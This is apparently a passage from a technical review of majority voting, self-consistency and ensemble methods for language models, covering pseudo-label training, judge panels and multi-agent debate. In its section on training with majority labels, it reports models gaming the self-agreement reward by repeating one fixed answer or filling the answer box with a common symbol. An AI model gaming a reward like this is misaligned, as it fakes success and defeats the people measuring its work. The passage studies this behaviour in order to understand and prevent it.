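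That percentage makes the method look better than it is, because nearly all the correct rewards are zeros. On a question with a wrong label, every sample that earns a reward is wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* offers a better explanation. A training step averages over many problems, and if the errors on different problems are unrelated, they push the model in different directions and largely cancel. In five models, the update from majority labels pointed in nearly the same direction as the update from true labels. Randomly flipping up to 30% of the true labels did not harm that direction, but flipping the same share according to a common rule destroyed it. The match holds for one step at a time, and training on true answers still gave better final results.

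### Rising agreement and collapsing accuracy

When a model trains for long enough on its own majority answers, its errors can stop being unrelated, and its samples can then agree more while accuracy falls. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority answers from 32 samples per problem and tested it on competition problems outside the training set. When they trained it on DAPO, a collection of 17,398 problems, test accuracy at first rose as fast as with true answers and roughly doubled. It peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while agreement among the samples jumped. The model had begun to write near-random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem.

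A model that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself, so it earns the full reward without having to solve anything. *JURY-RL* describes a related trick, in which a model fills the answer box with a common symbol.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared majority voting with several rewards based on a model's own confidence. Accuracy rose and then fell with all of them, and when it collapsed depended more on the starting model than on the details of the method. *From the Inside Out* (2026) found that agreement among Qwen2.5-7B's answers on AIME 2024 grew much faster when the model was trained on majority answers than when it was trained on correct ones, without a matching gain in accuracy.

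The starting model's earlier training also matters. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that self-generated rewards improved Qwen models in mathematics and science, where they had extensive earlier training, but did not improve Llama models. A small Llama model did improve when the researchers first trained it on more mathematical text and on written-out reasoning.

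Drawing more samples per problem does not help when the modal answer, the one the model is most likely to give, is wrong. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) split the error of a majority label as Domingos's formula does. More samples reduce only the chance that the vote misses the modal answer. Their training method limits the damage from such misses, but they state that a wrong modal answer generally cannot be detected without outside information.

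### How one answer takes over

If the model's most common answer to each problem were wrong, that would explain why it becomes confident in many different wrong answers. It would not explain why the model ends up giving the same answer to every problem, or why the number of training problems matters. In experiments by He and colleagues, training was stable with up to 128 problems and unstable with 512 or more.

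Peize Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposes an explanation. In Ding's model, each problem has two possible answers, and the log-odds of one of them are

z = u + λv

Here u belongs to the one problem, v is common to all of them, and λ measures how strongly the common part acts. In a real model, v could be a favourite number or a habit of formatting. Let p be the probability of the answer. With three samples per problem, training on the majority pushes z by an average amount proportional to

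F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

This formula also gives the accuracy gained by going from one vote to three. The extra votes always make the answer that already leads more likely to win.

Suppose half the problems have p = 0.6 and half have p = 0.4. Their pushes are +0.048 and −0.048, which cancel in the common part v. If a chance fluctuation in v raises the probabilities to 0.65 and 0.45, the pushes become +0.068 and −0.025. Their sum is positive, so v moves further in the same direction. If the problems instead start at 0.95 and 0.05, a fluctuation to 0.96 and 0.06 gives pushes of +0.035 and −0.050, which move v back. The change between these two behaviors happens when the higher probability is about 0.79, so a common bias grows only while the model's probabilities are not yet close to 0 or 1.

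Training is then a race. The part u learns only from its own problem, so with N problems it receives 1/N of the training. The common part learns from every problem. With a small N, the model becomes confident on each problem before a common bias can grow, and with a large N the bias has time to win. Ding derives the number of problems at which this happens:

critical number ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² × ln(F* / F₀))

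Here δ is the size of the initial fluctuation, F₀ is the push at the start of training and F* = 0.096 is the largest possible push. If δ = 0.01, λ = 0.1 and the problems start at a probability of 0.62, the critical number is about 900.

Simulations confirmed the formula, which is expected because they share its assumptions. Ding also trained a small neural network on its own majority answers. Removing the common direction from the network prevented the collapse entirely, and restoring it brought the collapse back, which is strong evidence for the mechanism in that network. However, the theory's predictions from the network's initial state were right no more often than predicting collapse every time. No one has yet run the same intervention on a large language model.

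The explanation fits the remedies that worked for Shafayat and colleagues. They computed majority answers once, from the original model, and used them as labels for the whole run. Training became stable and reached about the same accuracy. With fixed labels, a constant answer earns a reward only on problems that happen to have that label. Training on the third of the problems with the highest initial agreement also delayed the collapse for at least three passes through the data, as Ding's theory would predict for confident models. Their simplest remedy was to stop training at the peak, which they could find using true answers for 1% of the problems. Fixing the labels and selecting high-agreement problems require no answer key, but neither corrects majority answers that were wrong at the start.

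### Results on newer models, and a comparison

Most of this evidence is old for this field, and no one appears to have published results with and without voting for the leading models of 2026. Bahuguna tried three models trained to reason but could not complete the test on any of them. One was unavailable from the hosting service, and the others often reached their output limit before answering. In Althoubi's tests of fairly recent models with reasoning on, voting over eight samples added only about a point on competition mathematics.

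*Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) analyses 1.4 million stored answers from recent reasoning models, including Qwen3.6-35B, to study how much one can infer about voting from incomplete records. In one example, 8 of 20 stored answers are right. A vote among nine answers drawn from this set is right 20.5% of the time if the 12 wrong answers are all the same, and 97.8% of the time if they all differ. Published scores usually give only the number of right answers, so one cannot tell from them how a vote would have turned out.

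One study, cited by Bahuguna, suggests that newer models still repeat their errors. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about nine in ten financial questions correctly. When the researchers varied the inputs without changing their meaning, 60% of the errors recurred in at least 80% of the versions. A vote over the versions would have kept those errors.

The models in the table below all date from 2024 or earlier. The last column gives the most likely reason for each result. Several of these reasons are inferences, and no experiment has isolated them.

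| Task | Model | Samples per question | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | What decided the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote, school mathematics (GSM8K) | PaLM 540B | 40 | 56.5% | 74.4% | Wrong answers scattered |
| Vote, coin flips | UL2 20B | 40 | 50.4% | 50.5% | The model was probably guessing |
| Vote, GPQA Diamond, all 198 questions | Qwen2.5-7B | 64 | 34.2% | 36.9% | Large gains on an easier subset |
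| Vote, GPQA Diamond, 151 held-out questions | Qwen2.5-7B | 64 | 31.8% | 31.8% | Gains and losses cancelled |
| Vote, GPQA Diamond, all 198 questions | Llama-3-8B | 64 | 27.3% | 31.3% | Fewer but larger gains |
| Vote, questions on long texts (QuALITY) | Llama-3.3-70B | 8 | 87.3% | 87.0% | Few stray errors left to remove |
| Training on majority answers, AIME 2024 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 64 | 12.9% | 40.2% | Label errors unrelated across problems |
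| Training on majority answers, GPQA Diamond | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 64 | 29.1% | 27.7% | Majority answers mostly wrong, with few options to scatter over |
| Long training on majority answers, DAPO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 32 | Starting level | About double, then collapse | One answer spread to all problems |

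## Combining answers from different models

A vote among one model's samples tends towards that model's most likely answer. Another model's most likely answer may be different, so a vote among several models can correct an error that one of them would keep repeating. This works only if the models do not share too many mistakes, and most measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that they share many.

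### When other models can outvote an error

Suppose three models, A, B and C, always give their most likely answers, and we keep A's answer if all three differ. The vote then overrules A only when B and C agree with each other against it. It is more accurate than A alone if

P(A is wrong, B and C are right) > P(A is right, B and C share a wrong answer)

Suppose three models, A, B and C, each answer 70% of a set of two-answer questions correctly, and their answers are combined by majority vote. If their errors are independent, B and C outvote a wrong answer from A on 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 14.7% of the questions and a right answer from A on 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 6.3%, so voting raises accuracy by 8.4 points over A alone. If all three models err on the same questions, voting doesn't raise accuracy.

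| How the errors overlap | Correlation between two models' errors | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| No two models err on the same question | −0.43 | 100% |
| Independent | 0 | 78.4% |
| Each error is shared with exactly one other model | 0.29 | 55% |
| All three err on the same questions | 1 | 70% |

The vote is least accurate when errors come in pairs, because two wrong models then outvote a right one on 45% of the questions, although this is not the case with the highest correlation. The average correlation between models therefore does not determine how accurate their vote will be.

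A vote can also be less accurate than its best member, even if the models' errors are independent. If model A is right 90% of the time and models B and C are each right 70% of the time, the vote on two-answer questions is right only 86.8% of the time. With more possible answers, B and C can both be wrong without agreeing. If they give the same wrong answer only a third of the time when both are wrong, the vote is right 92.2% of the time.

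### How often models share wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. They used 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. On average, models that were both wrong chose the same option 42% of the time on the Hugging Face questions, where random choice among the wrong options would give 13%, and 60% of the time on HELM, where it would give 33%.

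Even unrelated models can choose the same wrong answer more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If one of three wrong options attracts 70% of all errors and the others 15% each, two unrelated models that are both wrong will agree 53.5% of the time. So the figures do not show how much of the agreement comes from similar training and how much from the questions, though shared errors make a vote less accurate in either case.

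On the Hugging Face data, agreement on errors was 6.6 points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after Kim and colleagues adjusted for such similarities. A Google model and a model from the company Writer have no publicly known connection, but they gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the HELM questions that both got wrong.

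Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that uses the probabilities a model gives to each option. For each question, they calculate the chance that one answer drawn from each model would match, and average this over the questions. They then compare it with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy whose errors are spread evenly over the wrong options:

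similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For example, suppose two models each give the right option an average probability of 0.6 on four-option questions. Their expected agreement is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 / 3 = 0.41. If they actually agree 65% of the time, their similarity is 0.40.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty probably does not explain the trend. Mistakes in the answer keys might explain some of it. Good models would all choose a correct answer that the key marks wrong, and such questions make up a larger share of a good model's apparent errors.

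These results seem to conflict with those of Tan and colleagues because the two studies measure different things. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors, but they included questions that Llama got right, while Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong. Tan and colleagues also required all of Llama's responses to repeat the error, and they used free-text questions, on which there are many more ways to be wrong.

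Both figures can describe the same pair of models. If one model is consistently wrong on 100 questions and a second is wrong on 40 of them, the second might usually give the same wrong answer as the first on 24, but give it in every sample on only 10. The rate of shared errors is then 60% by one measure (24 of 40) and 10% by the other (10 of 100). Tan and colleagues' figure shows that a second model can often expose a stable error, but not that a vote would correct the other 90%.

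Models can also share mistakes on questions that aren't multiple choice. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) report that when several models were wrong on a problem from the MATH benchmark, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3% on legal questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the paper interprets as knowledge that the group has but cannot extract by voting. This is weak evidence of knowledge, since 15 random guesses at a four-option question would include the right answer about as often.

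### Five open models on four benchmarks

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested whether any way of combining answers helps when nothing outside the models can check them. They used five open models, with 4 to 235 billion parameters, and four sets of yes-or-no or true-or-false questions:

- 100 questions of fact from BoolQ.
- 100 scenarios from Com2Sense, which the model had to judge as sensible or not.
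- 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions.
- 100 forecasting questions about events after the models' training data ended.

For every question, they drew 25 samples from each model at temperature 0.7 and another 25 at temperature 1. They also asked each model how confident it was and what share of language models would answer yes. They then compared five rules for combining the answers: a majority vote, the single most confident answer, a vote weighted by confidence, a vote weighted by each answer's predicted popularity, and the "surprisingly popular" rule, explained below.

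The table averages their results over the models at temperature 1, with votes taken only among samples from the same model. The Com2Sense average covers four models.

| Rule | BoolQ | Com2Sense | Humanity's Last Exam | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 72.0% | 63.7% | 19.7% | 50.7% |
| Majority vote | 73.6% | 46.4% | 18.9% | 50.1% |
| Most confident answer | 71.8% | 48.1% | 15.6% | 52.5% |
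| Weighted by confidence | 73.8% | 46.1% | 15.6% | 50.5% |
| Weighted by predicted popularity | 71.9% | 44.2% | 18.8% | 49.1% |
| Surprisingly popular | 74.0% | 49.7% | 19.3% | 50.5% |

No rule for combining answers was consistently better than a single sample, even with 125 votes per question pooled from all five models. Weighting votes by stated confidence helped little because confidence tracked agreement among samples about as closely as it tracked correctness.

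The failure to find a general improvement is a solid result, but the separate benchmarks are weaker evidence than they look. Accuracies on Humanity's Last Exam are far below the 50% expected from guessing. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues mention one of 5.7%, or two questions out of 35. The exam's makers had screened out questions that leading models could answer. With only two possible answers, this leaves mostly questions on which models choose the wrong one. Voting cannot be expected to work on such questions, and 35 are too few to measure small differences between rules for combining answers.

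The forecasts have a different problem, which is that the models probably had no useful information about these events, since single samples were right about half the time. No rule for combining their answers can supply that information.

A difference in how the study prompted for or scored the answers seems more likely than voting to explain the large drop on Com2Sense. For three of the four models, the majority answer was more than 20 points less accurate than a single sample. Voting could cause this only if, on many questions, a large share of the samples were right but the majority was wrong. In that case, a new set of 25 samples should change the majority answer on about 8% of the combinations of model and question, by a rough calculation. But the majority answer changed between the two temperatures on only 1.5% of them.

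The study also asked for only a yes or no, without written reasoning, so its results do not contradict the gains that Wang and colleagues found on arithmetic. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute such gains to the fact that mathematical answers can be checked, but Wang and colleagues used no such check in their voting. A better explanation is that the wrong answers differed from one another.

Language models agree with each other, but not only because they have learned the same facts. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested this by giving models 10,000 random strings of 32 characters and making them choose A, B, C or D after each. No choice was correct, yet several pairs of models agreed more than chance would predict, with Cohen's kappa as high as 0.35, which means agreeing 51% of the time if chance agreement is 25%. Kappa corrects for a general preference for one letter, so the models must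 have responded similarly to something in the strings. The test does not show how much this similarity contributes to errors on real questions.

### The surprisingly popular rule

Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a rule in 2017 for cases where most people are wrong but a minority knows the right answer. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer. The rule picks the answer that is more common than people predicted, even if another answer is more common.

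Denisov-Blanch and colleagues illustrate the rule with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. (The capital is Harrisburg.) Suppose 80% of people say yes and expect 95% to agree with them. The other 20% say no, but they expect 80% to say yes because they know the mistake is common. The average prediction is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92% for yes, which leaves 8% for no. The rule picks no because 20% of people say no, more than the 8% predicted.

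The "surprisingly popular" method chooses the answer that is more common than people predicted. It works because the people who know the right answer also know that others will get it wrong. Prelec and his colleagues proved that the method finds the right answer if people answer honestly, predict others' answers without bias, and include some who have access to the right answer.

Samples from one model do not include an informed minority. Those that say no come from the same weights as those that say yes, so they carry no extra information about the others' mistake. Different models could in principle include such a minority, but Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found no stable sign of one. A small error in predicting the votes can also decide the result, because the rule picks the answer that gets more votes than predicted. If 80% of the samples wrongly say yes and the average prediction is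 70%, the rule picks yes, but it would pick no if the average prediction were above 80%.

As a diagnostic, the researchers reversed the rule's choices. The reversed rule was right on 80% of the questions from Humanity's Last Exam and about half the time on the other sets. The original rule therefore usually chose wrong answers on the exam and did about as well as chance elsewhere, so its signal can't identify correct answers. One passage in the paper's appendix reports large gains on the exam from the original rule, but the results in the table above show none.

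Other rules that use more than the vote count may do better. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) describes the surprisingly popular rule as theoretically weaker than a majority vote when the voters are language models. It proposes three alternatives that also use how the models' answers relate to one another, and reports that they almost always beat both rules.

### Panels of model judges

A model that grades answers tends to accept mistakes it would make itself. After adjusting for the graded models' accuracy, Goel and colleagues found that nine judge models gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Developers often use a panel of judges to avoid depending on one model's biases.

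Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave four tests to a panel of nine models from seven families. In three of them, the models judged inferences in ordinary language, such as whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority opinion of 100 people counted as correct. In the fourth, RewardBench, the models chose the better of two responses.

| Test | Effective number of judges | Best single judge | Vote of nine |
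|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.2 | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| SNLI | 2.4 | 84.2% | 77.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.5 | 91.2% | 88.7% |
| RewardBench | 2.0 | 95.5% | 92.7% |

Five judges had an average effective number of 1.96 on MNLI, and adding four more raised it only to 2.18. The effective number does not predict how accurate a vote will be, but voting was also little more accurate than the best single judge. Removing any one of six judges made the panel more accurate on MNLI. Using judges from different companies did not help much either, since the three pairs of judges with the most similar errors each came from two different companies. Weighting judges by their accuracy hardly changed the results.

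The comparison with the best judge is somewhat unfair to panels, because finding that judge requires an answer key. On MNLI the average judge was right 67.5% of the time, so the panel was 4.5 points better than a judge picked at random. When all nine judges agreed, the panel was wrong on 9.1% of items, compared with 36.9% of the rest. Kohli calculates that independent judges would almost never be unanimously wrong, but some of the unanimous errors may be on ambiguous items on which the 100 people disagreed.

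*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared panels of older open models with two panels of recent leading models. One consisted of three Gemini models, and the other of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Every panel judged the same 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench and 300 from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset.

| Panel | RewardBench: error correlation | Average judge | Vote | PKU-SafeRLHF: error correlation | Average judge | Vote |
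|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models | 0.20 | 66% | 70.5% | 0.29 | 65% | 69.0% |
| Three Gemini models | 0.42 | 87% | 88.2% | 0.32 | 65% | 65.3% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 0.56 | 92% | 93.3% | 0.60 | 71% | 68.0% |
| All six leading models | 0.44 | 89% | 90.0% | 0.41 | 68% | 67.3% |
| All eleven | 0.19 | 78% | 91.5% | 0.25 | 67% | 71.3% |

The most accurate judges shared the most errors, although they came from different companies. On the safety pairs, the trio's vote was less accurate than its average member, which happens when exactly two of the three judges are wrong more often than exactly one is. On RewardBench, the errors of leading and open models had a correlation of only 0.07, so the mixed panel's judgments were the most independent. But its vote was less accurate there than the trio's, because weak judges add errors as well as independence. The mixed panel did best on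 the safety pairs, but with only 300 pairs, its lead could easily be chance.

Sampling one judge repeatedly helps even less than combining different models. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that a small Qwen judge scored 46.3% with one sample, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Their panels of different models also did worse than would be expected if the models' errors were independent.

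Researchers have reported high error correlations for forecasts too, but these are harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives an average correlation of 0.77 for three models on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Errors on yes-or-no events are correlated partly because all forecasters face the same outcome. Two forecasters who always say 50% have perfectly correlated errors, since both are too low whenever an event happens and too high whenever it doesn't. The comparison with people is fair only if the human figures come from similar questions.

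### Models that discuss before answering

In a *multi-agent debate*, several copies of a model, or several different models, answer a question, read one another's responses and answer again. After one or more rounds, a vote usually decides the final answer. The debate is meant to let a good argument change the other models' answers, whereas voting alone only counts them.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the effect of the discussion from that of the vote. They ran five copies of one model on seven tests of arithmetic, knowledge, common sense and preferences. The table shows average accuracy when every copy could read all the others' responses.

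| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote of five without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after three rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Vote after five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Discussion lowered the average for both models, and after three rounds several copies of Qwen did worse than one. Much of Qwen's drop came from the arithmetic test, where voting scored 99% without discussion and 67% after three rounds. On the other six tests, voting scored 73.2% without discussion and 73.4% after two rounds.

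Choi, Zhu and Li explain the lack of improvement with a model in which each participant's belief is like an urn of balls. Say a participant has three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so its chance of answering correctly is 60%. It sees five answers, including its own, and adds a ball for each. If each answer also has a 60% chance of being right, it adds three right balls on average, so its expected chance of answering correctly is still six out of ten, or 60%. A quantity whose expected next value equals its current value is called a *martingale*.

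Discussion can still make the final vote less accurate, because it makes the answers more alike. If three of five models are right, a majority vote returns the right answer. If they instead keep copying randomly chosen peers until all agree, they settle on the right answer only three times in five. When five models answer independently and each is right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right 68.3% of the time. Copying until all agree lowers that to 60%.

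Conforming to the majority, by contrast, does not change which answer wins the vote. When the majority is wrong, conforming makes it unanimous and removes the disagreement that might have alerted a user. In the arithmetic test, participants must have abandoned many correct majority answers. When the researchers made participants keep any answer that matched the previous majority, Qwen's average after two rounds rose from about 73% to 76%, still slightly below a vote without discussion.

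Participants in the urn model count answers but do not evaluate arguments, so the model omits the main reason for having a debate. Defenders of debate have concentrated on this gap. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) cites a proof by Hu and colleagues that discussion can beat a vote under certain conditions. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that participants' chance of being right rises on average if they give more weight to confident answers and confidence is correlated with correctness. It also recommends more varied initial answers, which improve the debate's starting point but not the discussion itself. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) instead trains models to criticize the answers they read, and proves that accuracy improves if their criticism tends to favour the truth.

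These arguments give conditions for a successful debate, but whether models meet them has to be measured. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that debates can rely on models' stated confidence. Some of the reported gains are also small. *HCP-MAD* (2026) reports 54.04% on GPQA for a debate between different models and 52.53% for a simple vote, a difference of three questions if the test was the usual set of 198.

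Yang and colleagues saw much larger changes when they paired a weak judge with a strong one. A small Qwen judge's accuracy rose 24 points to 89.7% when it was paired with GLM-5.1, but GLM-5.1 scored 90.0% alone. The software also counted any unreadable first answer as a vote for "A" and did not record how often this happened. Yang and colleagues therefore do not attribute the improvement to discussion.

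The effect of debate probably depends on the model. *When Debate Helps* (2026) found little gain over voting for Qwen2.5-3B but a lasting gain for the newer Qwen3-4B. Debate helped more when voting more often missed a correct answer among the initial ones.

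## Methods for correcting a wrong consensus

If a model's most likely answer to a question is wrong, drawing more samples makes a majority vote more likely to return that answer. A remedy therefore has to change the answers the model tends to give, the way they are counted, the decision to vote at all, or the information available.

### Shuffling options and rewording prompts

Some wrong majorities come from how the question is presented. Suppose a model answers a four-option question. Half the time, it judges the options by their content and chooses the correct one with probability 40% and each wrong one with probability 20%. The other half of the time, it always picks "A". If a wrong option is in position A, that option gets 60% of the samples and the correct one gets 20%. If each option is placed in position A equally often, the correct option gets 32.5% and each wrong one gets 22.5%,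 so the most common answer in a large sample is correct.

Shuffling the options needs no extra samples. The user reorders the options in samples they would have drawn anyway, then counts votes by option text instead of by letter. But shuffling works only if the model favours the correct option based on its content. It can also lower accuracy, as it did in Ding's small check on two GPT models, presumably because the original order happened to put correct answers in positions the models favoured.

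Measuring the benefit of shuffling requires keeping the number of samples fixed. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) does this by comparing a vote over eight shuffled presentations of a question with a vote over eight repeats in the original order.

Rewording the prompt for each sample works in a similar way, assuming that different wordings lead to different mistakes. In one experiment in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, the small model Phi-4-mini judged whether a sentence answered a question, with a new wording on every call. A vote of three was 4.65 percentage points more accurate than a single call. Some of that gain may have come from voting alone, because the temperature was 2, which creates a lot of random error that any vote can reduce. In Faghih and colleagues' tests on school mathematics, a vote over wordings scored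 no higher than the original wording. Rewording also cannot fix mistakes that a model makes under every wording, such as those GPT-4.1 made for every person in Ding's study.

### Grouping equivalent answers

A correct answer can lose a vote because the model expresses it in several ways. Suppose a film is two hours long and a model gives its length as follows:

| Answer as written | Share of samples |
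|---|---|
| 90 minutes | 30% |
| 2 hours | 25% |
| 120 minutes | 25% |
| two hours | 20% |

A vote that counts only exact matches returns "90 minutes". If we first group the three ways of writing two hours, the correct answer wins with 70% of the votes.

*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) proves that grouping can only increase the correct answer's share, and gives a bound on the number of samples needed once that share is above one half. If the share is 70%, 58 samples are enough for the vote to be right at least 99% of the time. But grouping increases the shares of wrong answers too. If the film were 90 minutes long, the exact-match vote would have been right by luck, and grouping would have made it wrong.

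Grouping answers is reliable and takes little compute when a program can do it, for example by converting "42" and "42.0" to the same number. With free text, a rule that is too strict splits the correct answer across several groups, and one that is too loose might merge "90 minutes" with "120 minutes". Mouzouni describes the option of having GPT-4.1 mark each response as correct or incorrect before grouping. This is closer to grading than to grouping, so the grader's mistakes also affect the result.

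In *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, Oh and Lee (2026) train six special tokens that go at the end of each answer. The model's internal activity at these tokens gives a list of numbers representing the answer's meaning, and the method returns the answer whose list is most similar to those of the other answers. They compare this method with an exact-match vote and with asking the model to read all ten answers and pick the most consistent one. The table shows average accuracy on six short-answer tests.

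| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 64.3% | 74.0% | 81.4% | None |
| Exact-match vote | 72.2% | 77.1% | 82.7% | Under 0.01% |
| The model picks from the list | 67.7% | 75.4% | 82.5% | 7–18% |
| Learned similarity | 72.3% | 76.8% | 82.6% | 0.2–0.9% |

Learned similarity did about as well as exact matching, which is unsurprising when the answers are numbers or option letters. Even on trivia, where the same name can appear in several forms, accuracy rose only from 72.7% to 74.1% for Llama-3.1-8B and fell from 56.1% to 55.5% for Qwen. Learned similarity is more useful for long answers, which almost never match exactly. On open-ended questions about common misconceptions, it raised the share of truthful answers from 39.9% to 43.5% for the smaller Llama model, but only from 48.0% to 48.8% for the larger one. It requires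 access to the model's weights, which users of most commercial models do not have.

When the larger Llama model picked from the list itself, 50.6% of its answers were truthful. Oh and Lee point out that a model doing this sometimes chooses a better answer than the majority's. It is then judging correctness, which can help or hurt depending on how well it judges.

### Giving some votes more weight

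A weighted vote adds up a score for each sample instead of counting every sample as one. On a two-answer question with success rate q, the correct answer wins a large weighted vote if

q × average weight of correct samples > (1 − q) × average weight of wrong samples

Correct samples need more than 1.5 times the weight of wrong ones if q is 0.4, and more than four times if q is 0.2.

Weighted voting usually takes its weights from the model's confidence in each sample, but confidence rarely differs enough between right and wrong answers to the same question. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a model that is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 5% of the time on hard ones. If the model reports 95% confidence in every answer to an easy question and 5% in every answer to a hard one, it is perfectly calibrated,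 but all its samples for any one question get equal weight, so the weighted vote gives the same result as an unweighted one.

The best measure tested was the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether its own answer was correct. Given a right and a wrong answer to the same question, this measure scored the right one higher 62.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best-calibrated measure was the least useful for voting.

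Across nine models and four benchmarks, weighting ten samples by this measure raised accuracy by an average of 1.1% in relative terms, so a score of 70% would become about 70.8%. The larger benefit was a saving in samples, since a plain vote needed 18.6 on average to match ten weighted ones. Taubenfeld and colleagues explain the saving with an example in which a model answers a two-answer question correctly 60% of the time. Both votes converge to the correct answer, but a plain vote needs about 40 samples to be right 90% of the time, while a weighted vote needs fewer than ten if correct samples have twice the weight of wrong ones.

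Althoubi found no significant improvement over a plain vote in any of 280 combinations of weighting method, model and benchmark. This is compatible with Taubenfeld and colleagues' result, because they had about 17,000 questions, enough to detect a gain of less than a percentage point, while Althoubi's benchmarks had 83 to 500 each. Taubenfeld and colleagues also used a labelled tenth of their questions to tune how strongly confidence affected the vote.

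Other reported gains are also small or hard to interpret:

- In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a plain vote over 16 answers to trivia questions scored 78.6% and a confidence-weighted vote 79.1%. Always choosing the correct answer when it was among the 16 would have scored 87.2%, so weighting closed about a twentieth of the gap.
- *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that weighting by stated confidence beat a plain vote on eight classification tasks. But only the weighted runs asked the model for its confidence, and this change of prompt may have affected the answers themselves.
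- *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) gives more weight to answers with coherent reasoning, and describes its own gains as small in absolute terms.

*Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) proposes stopping low-confidence samples before they finish, and its method can keep only the most confident 10%. This saves computation and can change the result more than mild weighting does. It also lowers accuracy more if the model is most confident when it is wrong. Althoubi's null result does not cover such filtering.

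### Testing whether reasoning leads to the same answer again

Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, weight answers by the model's behaviour instead of its confidence. They cut each chain of reasoning three quarters of the way through, have the model write a new ending, and give an answer more weight if it appears both times.

Let c be the chance that a correct answer reappears and w the chance that a wrong one does. On a two-answer question, if the new ending changes the answer, each answer gets one vote and they cancel. So only repeated answers matter, and the correct answer wins a large vote if q × c > (1 − q) × w, or equivalently

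q > w / (c + w)

For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on science olympiad problems, c averaged 66.0% and w averaged 22.3%. At those rates, the correct answer could win when the success rate was just over 25%, instead of the usual 50%.

This estimate probably overstates how many wrong majorities the method can correct. The formula is for questions with two possible answers, but the rates come from problems with many possible answers and are averaged over all the wrong answers. Rare wrong answers may be easy to correct, while the one that wins the vote keeps reappearing.

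In tests of five reasoning models on four benchmarks, the method needed a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens than plain voting to reach the accuracy at which plain voting levels off, even counting the tokens for the new endings. It could also raise the final accuracy. For Ministral3-14B on the science problems, plain voting levelled off at 14.2%, while the new weights reached about 17%. The method gave little or no benefit for Nemotron3-30B on two mathematics contests, where plain voting already did well. It also requires software that can restart a model from the middle of its own reasoning, which many commercial services do not allow.

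### Using two labelled calls to decide whether to vote

If none of these methods changes the modal answer, one can still avoid voting where it lowers accuracy. Bahuguna's gates were meant to identify such cases for each question without labels, but they did not improve accuracy. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* gives a test for a whole task. The test requires a set of questions that each have two possible answers, with the correct one known, and two calls to the model per question.

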